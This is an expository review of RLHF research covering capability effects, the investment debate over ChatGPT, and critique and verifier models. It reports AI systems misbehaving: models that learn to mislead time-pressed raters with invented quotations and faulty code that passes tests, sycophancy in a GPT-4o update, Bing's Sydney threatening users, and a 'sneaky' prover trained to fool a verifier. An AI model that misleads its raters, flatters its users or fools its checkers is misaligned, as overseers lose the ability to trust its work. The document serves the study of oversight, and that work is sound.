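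Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which response people judged less harmful, presumably because a good robbery plan is helpful to someone who asks for one. Language models trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful responses. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons stayed very helpful and were far less harmful.

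RLHF's effect on capability depended on model size. Small models lost accuracy on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and scored about the same when given some. The main exception was TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, where the large models didn't improve. The preference comparisons used in training came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so they may have suited the small models badly.

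Anthropic's models didn't need pretraining text mixed in, which doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's results. On HellaSwag, which both groups used, plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's largest model by four points but raised the score of Anthropic's. The two groups worded the questions and trained the models differently, so the loss from RLHF seems to depend on details of the method as well as on the size of the model.

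### New ability or easier access to old ability

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others. The instruction-following figure is so high partly because extra pretraining does little to improve that skill. A gain of 130 is roughly what a model with 1.3 billion parameters needs to match one with 175 billion trained on the same amount of text.

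RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice sections of a large set of exams. The average was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Individual exam scores moved in both directions. The score on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. These exams are short, so a few questions can produce changes of this size. The report has no equivalent comparison for written answers, because the way OpenAI collected them favours a model that follows instructions.

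Careful prompting could also achieve much of what RLHF did. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with good examples. In one of Ouyang's examples, a question about what a piece of code does, plain GPT-3 answered correctly about half the time, so the knowledge was already there but unreliable. Anthropic's tests on programming problems are clearer evidence. RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter model modestly, and a prompt with a couple of code examples improved the same model without RLHF slightly more.

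But some evidence suggests that RLHF did more than make the model choose its usual best answer more often. In those programming tests, Bai and colleagues let the model try each problem up to 100 times and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. The RLHF model did better at every number of attempts. If training had only made the usual best answer more frequent, the advantage should have disappeared or reversed with more attempts, as it did in Verma's experiments.

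The mathematics of the objective leaves room for both. Ignoring the pretraining text, the model that maximises it exactly is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF therefore re-weights responses that the starting model could already produce, and a response with zero probability stays at zero. But when β is 0.02, a lead of one point in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A model could in principle go from almost never writing a correct proof to nearly always writing one, and anyone using it would call that a new ability. Training in practice stops well short of this optimum, and a reward model built on quick human judgements wouldn't reliably recognise the proof anyway.

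In the language models of 2020 to 2023, RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to use. This still counts as capability, because someone who types a plain request gets a useful answer much more often. This gain differs from knowing more or reasoning better, and only a small part of it shows up in exam scores.

### Misled raters

Raters can reward a wrong answer because it sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged 250 outputs that each model had produced before training and 250 it produced after. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

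Raters approved more of the outputs after RLHF, even though the models were hardly more accurate. When the answers were wrong, raters also accepted them more often:

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
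| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the rater wrote. Raters missed these faults even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being right, people accepted far fewer of the wrong answers.

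The results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* are weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive than they first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) showed that the training had been far from ordinary. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after fewer than 500, which made about 87% of the questions impossible to answer from what the model could see. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded, which could teach the model to be persuasive but not to be right.

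Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

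Wen's group replied that the missing information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long document either. Some real supervision does work that way, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the cuts. The results on story questions are therefore weak evidence about typical RLHF. The programming result is stronger, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too, and nobody has rerun that experiment without the cuts. Chandna's group showed that accuracy can rise under better conditions, but didn't repeat the tests with human raters, so their work doesn't show whether the remaining errors are easy to spot.

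### Flattery and overconfidence

Chandna's group accepts that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and notes that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. Paid raters have instructions and are supposed to check the answer, but users may reward a reply because it feels good.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The same kind of training had thus both restrained sycophancy and encouraged it, depending on whose approval it rewarded.

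RLHF isn't the only cause of sycophancy, since Ren's group found that it also rose with capability among base models.

RLHF can also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next word a probability that matches how often it occurs, so base models can be well calibrated. RLHF does not reward this match, and it concentrates probability on whatever scores well. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

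A model's overconfidence also depends on the base model that developers start with. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a US medical licensing question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at similar confidence. This compares two generations of models, so it doesn't measure RLHF's effect, but it does mean that a chatbot's overconfidence alone doesn't prove that RLHF caused it.

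### How the effect divides

InstructGPT's gains were mostly in capability, in the sense of usefulness. Its raters put helpfulness first and preferred its answers by a large margin, while its default toxicity didn't change. The clearest safety gain was that it made up facts about half as often in tasks based on a supplied text. A more capable model would probably also make fewer such errors, but this comparison held the underlying model fixed, and the benchmark results give no sign that the model had become better at reading, so it is reasonable to count at least part of the drop as safety.

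The evidence that RLHF improved safety is stronger for Anthropic's training. Resistance to harmful requests is unlikely to come from scale alone, since Ren's group found that more capable base models were easier to jailbreak. Anthropic collected comparisons specifically for safety, and its large models lost little or nothing on most benchmarks. Training with the same algorithm on only the helpfulness comparisons produced a model that was easier to misuse. How much RLHF improves safety rather than capability therefore depends heavily on what developers ask raters to compare.

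Sycophancy and poor calibration reduce RLHF's safety benefit, but the available measurements don't show precisely by how much. Both problems matter more as the work gets harder to judge, because RLHF trains models on human judgement without improving that judgement. A rater who misses a bug in a program will still reward the program, and fitting the reward model more carefully won't correct that error.

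## RLHF: what it did to products, investment and timing

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, people working on AI safety were arguing about whether RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano later guessed that his own work had sped up its arrival by a few days. Oliver Habryka thought ChatGPT had sped it up by two to four months, and gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT. The two estimates are of different things, and working out RLHF's effect from either requires judging how good ChatGPT would have been without it.

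### Christiano's case for the work

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated human feedback for the first project, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

Christiano saw RLHF as a step towards amplification, in which people use AI systems to solve parts of a problem that is too hard to judge as a whole. He wanted a language-model version of RLHF by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early prototype in 2017 didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined that year and wanted to move on from RLHF to debate between AI systems. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019.

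Christiano published his defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, on 25 January 2023. He argued that it is hard to work on the deeper problems of alignment before anyone has built the basic solution. Debate and similar methods also need one of RLHF's main parts, a way to learn a reward from an expensive human judge. He didn't think every improvement to RLHF counted as alignment work.

He accepted that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, but expected the resulting acceleration to be small because safety researchers were a small fraction of the people in AI and weren't trying to speed it up. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation learning worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding RLHF back would partly lead to faster progress later.

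### The estimates in dollars and weeks

Habryka was baffled to read this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka explained the figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% depending on the year, and that half of this variation came from how well products did. Products could therefore account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that, which seemed modest to him for the biggest AI product in years. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate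 of its impact by half.

Another commenter thought the totals were far too high. A company spending $50 billion, at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, would be paying for about 55,000 people, but the largest technology companies had only 100,000–200,000 employees each. This commenter guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion combined, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase instead of 2–5%.

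Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. He estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought it forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly towards general-purpose AI than most AI spending did, so he counted it three to five times as heavily. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because ChatGPT might have changed the race between companies much more, and because he expected the extra investment to attract further investment.

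In a footnote he added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.2–0.5% of four years (1,461 days) is about three to seven days. But this calculation assumes a fixed head start. The head start can grow if an early product attracts money that pays for the next one.

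| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks |

None of these estimates is for RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4–8 weeks, before allowing for the possibility that somebody else would have done the same work. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well. If so, RLHF's share of his estimate of one to four weeks is close to zero.

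### Two versions of GPT-3.5

Christiano supported his claim by comparing two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's description of how it trained them. The company trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two.

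Two months after his post, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) published a larger test, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. They ran both models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, such as answering questions about a passage and labelling parts of speech. The RLHF model did about as well as its predecessor on most tasks and worse on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On one set of laptop reviews, where the task was to identify the writer's opinion of a particular feature, the older model scored 86.4% and the RLHF model 83.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the older model scored 85.4% and the RLHF model 85.9%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without directly improving performance.

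The comparison has some weaknesses. The group tested the older model on at most 1,000 items per dataset and the RLHF model on all of them, and OpenAI may have trained the two on different data. The older model's training also combined imitation with human feedback, since raters had picked out its best outputs, but it used no reward model or reinforcement learning. The older model is therefore a good stand-in for the simpler method OpenAI might have used instead of RLHF, but a poor one for a model trained without human judgement.

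Raters saw a much bigger difference in OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that going from supervised fine-tuning to RLHF improved raters' opinion of the answers more than making the model 130 times larger did. Beth Barnes, who also worked on alignment at OpenAI, suspects that this overstates the gain because OpenAI trained the model on its raters' preferences. Even a much smaller gain would count against the claim that imitation works nearly as well.

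Accuracy on standard tests is also a poor predictor of how a chatbot will behave when millions of strangers try to make it misbehave. One commenter guessed that RLHF helped only modestly with producing good responses but more with avoiding bad ones, and that decisions to release a product depend heavily on avoiding bad ones. If so, Ye's results and Habryka's claim about commercial importance are compatible.

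### The chat window and free access

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its easy chat format and its timing, because many people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Another commenter agreed that the free, convenient interface explained most of the excitement, and thought a system built from imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors just as much.

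A third had used text-davinci-002 for small-scale Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and had found it unimpressive. ChatGPT seemed much better on its first day. But ChatGPT differed from the older model in both RLHF and its training for conversation, so either or both could explain the apparent improvement. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so people had almost no time to react to RLHF without the chat window.

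Ye and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had optimised for chat and sold at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, performed about as well as the older model on most tasks. Their tests therefore detected little gain from the chat training. This fits Christiano's view that the public was reacting to abilities that already existed.

The interface and the training aren't fully separate causes, though. A company that expects its chatbot to produce offensive replies has a reason not to give everyone free access. Habryka thought controlling such replies had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that their underlying models were much weaker.

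### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in its Bing search engine. It repeated itself, argued with users, made romantic advances and threatened people who tried to hack it. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than the one then behind ChatGPT. Habryka took Sydney to show what a company could build with the next best method after RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable".

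The evidence that Sydney lacked RLHF at launch is good but circumstantial. The writer Gwern pointed out that RLHF is complicated and Microsoft had little time to set it up, and that Sydney repeated itself much as a base model does. Microsoft's account of its safety work described fine-tuning, simulated attacks and filters, but didn't mention reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, mentioned RLHF when describing an update, so Microsoft was probably using some by then.

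An essay in Communications of the ACM raised the different possibility that Microsoft had applied its existing RLHF system to a newer model and the system hadn't worked. In that case, Sydney would be an example of RLHF failing.

Sydney is a poor test of Christiano's claim, even if it had no RLHF. A commenter noted that it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA chatbot, neither of which had RLHF, did not. Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Sydney could also search the web, where it found descriptions of its own strange behaviour and text that users had planted to steer it. Its behaviour got worse in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each one to a few turns. Microsoft kept the product online, so "unviable" was too strong.

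Sydney shows that a powerful model with hurried fine-tuning can embarrass the company that releases it. Christiano's alternative was careful training on good dialogues, but nobody released a GPT-3.5 chatbot trained that way for the public to compare.

### Who else would have done it

Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He was confident that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was also motivated by safety. Anthropic had RLHF too, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams that had formed without links to Christiano's.

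*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a history by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, supports Habryka's account of who did the work. By 2021, Schulman was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. He presented it partly as an alignment project because a model that looks things up might be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. One person from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

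Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that was important for the later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalled that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo adds that people who said somebody else would do the work often meant other alignment researchers, who were using the same excuse.

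Adoption soon spread beyond the three companies in Ngo's history. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers, lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama-2 among the systems that used RLHF in 2023. Meta, which wasn't one of the three, released Llama-2 after ChatGPT's success, so Llama-2 is evidence that competitors could copy RLHF quickly, but only weak evidence that they would have developed it by themselves.

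### What later work took from RLHF

RLHF left companies with teams of raters, methods for turning their judgements into reward models, and software for running reinforcement learning on large language models. Companies kept using these as the models changed. In May 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI described how it had made five major updates to that model in ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). It followed the familiar sequence of taking a pretrained model and doing supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then applied rewards, including the user ratings that had encouraged flattery.

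Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can use much of the same training machinery as RLHF, with a program in place of the reward model. RLHF may therefore have made the later reasoning models easier to build. Nobody in this dispute has estimated how much sooner they arrived as a result.

The plan to use RLHF also gave OpenAI a reason to build larger models. Irving recalled that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to make the models stronger. Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3, has said that the smaller models weren't smart enough for RLHF. One of Amodei's colleagues recalled that the safety team also studied scaling because it wanted to forecast AI progress and be taken seriously.

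This may have affected timing more than RLHF did through its direct effect on ChatGPT. Christiano thought the best argument that the work had done harm was about safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not about RLHF. He told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

The safety benefits that Christiano hoped for were slower to appear. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by about two orders of magnitude. He found it a compelling objection that researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and meanwhile done work that suited smaller models. Ngo is more critical, arguing that the promised next step in human oversight mostly never came and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

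Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, disagreed with Ngo in the comments on his post. Marks thinks RLHF was the right first step, because without it researchers couldn't tell whether debate's results came from the debate itself or just from the human labels that came with it. He found most of Christiano's case solid in retrospect, but not the argument about storing up faster progress for later. He also agreed that many of Ngo's examples of alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable and so sped up investment.

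### The estimates in 2026

Ngo sides with Habryka and calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He doesn't estimate the acceleration in weeks, and says he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. A commenter reminded him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of mainstream alignment work, had praised OpenAI's 2020 summarization research for measuring how far a reward model could be pushed before it broke down. Ngo replied that this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

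Investment has since grown. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies' capital spending had overtaken global investment in oil and gas production. ChatGPT's effect may not have been limited to a one-off $10 billion, which looks small beside these sums. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long.

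Suppose that AI spending grows by 60% a year and that a product makes all of that growth happen four weeks earlier. Spending at any moment is then 1.6^(4/52) times what it would have been, or about 3.7% higher. The increase is less than $2 billion when the industry spends $50 billion a year, and more than $18 billion when it spends $500 billion. So the investment boom makes Habryka's dollar figure look low as a measure of the lasting effect, but it doesn't show whether his estimate in weeks was better than Christiano's.

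The timing of GPT-4 is more informative. Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have discovered how good language models had become by GPT-4's release, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge of attention forward by at most about 15 weeks. It probably brought powerful AI forward by less, since progress also depends on chips, research and spending that companies had already planned. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks then looks too high, although eight is still possible. The effect could have been larger if OpenAI, without ChatGPT's success, would have released GPT-4 only to developers, or if the race between Google and Microsoft made both companies permanently more aggressive.

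## Critique models: from helping human raters to training better models

RLHF passes raters' mistakes on to the model, so one way to improve it is to help raters make fewer of them. A critique model helps by listing problems in an answer, which the rater can then check. Researchers have since used similar models to choose among answers and to reward other models during training, with large gains in mathematics.

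### Help in finding flaws

Critique models depend on criticisms being easier to check than to produce. A reviewer who would have missed a bug in a long program can often confirm it once someone points to the line. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea at OpenAI. The group hoped that a critic as capable as the model that wrote the answer would help people notice flaws they tend to miss.

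They fine-tuned large language models on human examples of two tasks, summarising some aspect of a text and criticising such summaries. They trained one model on both tasks, so it had about the same knowledge to draw on when criticising as when writing. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms on screen. The model had written some of the summaries and people had written others, some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

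People listed about 50% more flaws with help, in roughly the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A longer list could just mean that raters accepted bad criticisms. The deliberate flaws help test this, because the person who planted each one knew what it was. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. This is direct evidence of better oversight, since the answers were the same and only the help differed. But most of the additional flaws were minor, and raters could check these summaries in ten minutes or less without help, so the experiment doesn't show how much critics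 help with work that people can't judge alone.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having the model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer contained a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect some flaws that it doesn't describe in its criticisms.

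On summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. The same was true of a type of logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Some of the gap on summaries may come from the model learning that certain writing styles tend to come with worse answers, rather than from hidden knowledge of particular flaws.

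This gap affects who benefits from the technique. A developer who wants to select or reward good answers needs only a score, so a model that detects flaws without explaining them is good enough, but a human rater needs the explanation.

The larger models could also use criticisms to rewrite their own summaries, so from the start the technique could be used to improve capability. It isn't clear that the criticisms themselves helped, though, because asking the model for several improved versions without any criticism and keeping the one it rated best seemed to work at least as well for a similar amount of computing.

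### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training.

Criticisms of a program are hard to judge when nobody knows what is wrong with it. The group therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as though they had found it in a review. It also asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, knowing which bug a good criticism should mention. The group used these rankings to train a reward model, which it then used to train the critic. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

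For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think some people could beat it, but the contractors in this comparison were the sort who supplied ChatGPT's training data. The 63% comes from bugs that a person had already caught, so it doesn't show how well CriticGPT does on bugs that people miss.

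The group looked for such bugs in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who worked without criticisms rated the "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the difference reflects both its skill at finding suspicious answers and the help it gave reviewers.

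Critiques may also influence raters unduly. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A shared critique can therefore pull people towards the same view, which is a problem if the view is wrong. McAleese and colleagues worried about the same effect in training data, where a critic could replace raters' scattered mistakes with consistent ones that a model would learn to exploit.

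### Invented bugs and human-critic teams

CriticGPT often reported bugs that didn't exist. It did this less than ChatGPT did when simply asked for a review, but much more than people did. Longer reviews found more real bugs and also invented more. The group could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised,

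where a larger λ favours longer reviews. They didn't know which balance would be best for training data.

Contractors who edited a review by CriticGPT produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. Raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). But the joint reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's reviews. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly filtered out false alarms.

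OpenAI said at the time that it was beginning to give such critics to its RLHF raters. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether data from raters using the critic trained a better or safer model, because running the whole process with and without the critic would have cost too much. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training.

### Critics that choose among answers

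The simplest way to turn a critic into a better problem-solver is best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a scorer picks one. Scorers for this purpose, often called verifiers, usually gave only a number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers at Google DeepMind to write out a check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over K separate checks:

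score(x, y) = (1/K) Σ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ),

where x is the problem, y the proposed solution and vᵢ the text of the i-th check. The group used K = 32.

In one of their examples, someone cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The correct saving is $34, but the proposed solution counted only one of the discounted services and got $42. A verifier that gave only a number scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its reasoning identified the missing service and scored it 0.0015.

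Choosing among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in this way raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. The same model wrote the solutions throughout, so the gain came entirely from better selection. No person read the checks, and Zhang and colleagues presented them as a way to improve reasoning.

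The same kind of verifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used verifiers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer in subjects where a simple program can't do the matching. This extends training with verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof usually has no final answer to match, and a model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a critic for proofs to train a model to write them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier, a check on the verifier, and a proof-writing model that trains against both.

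The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The group collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. In training, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the errors it lists are invented. The group therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's written analyses and trained a "meta-verifier" to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier was trained to score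 well on it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

The proof-writing model has to produce a proof and then an assessment of that proof. If the format is right, its reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's score for its own proof and m is the meta-verifier's score for the model's assessment. The table shows the rewards when m is 1.

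| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that fails to prove something therefore earns a higher reward if it reports the failure. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Afterwards, on competition problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is a safety gain as well as a capability gain, because users learn which proofs not to trust. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the model did this, and the training rewards honest reporting only of errors that the verifier can find. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a score of 1, the model earns the full reward for rating it perfect.

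The project needed less human help as it went on. At first, the verifier suggested possible errors to the mathematicians labelling new proofs, much as CriticGPT helped contractors. The group then automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported errors were real. A proof got the lowest reported score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and 1 if no analysis found a real error. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced the human labellers.

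For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticisms. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a maximum of 16 times. Mathematicians who graded the final proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

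These scores measure the whole system's performance and don't isolate the critic's contribution, because Shao and colleagues compared their model with other companies' models rather than with the same base model trained on final answers alone. The critic was still central to the method, since it supplied the training reward and guided the search for better proofs.

### Training for answers that people can check

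Training against a critic can also make a model's work easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's work, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

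The group then trained the large model (the prover) against a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. The prover alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, the group retrained the verifier with the new deceptive solutions included, so the same tricks stopped working. The aim was a pair of models with two properties:

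- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write.

Neural networks can only approximate these, but the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could judge its solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's.

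The checkable model gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained on correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%. This loss of accuracy, called the "legibility tax", is a kind of alignment tax.

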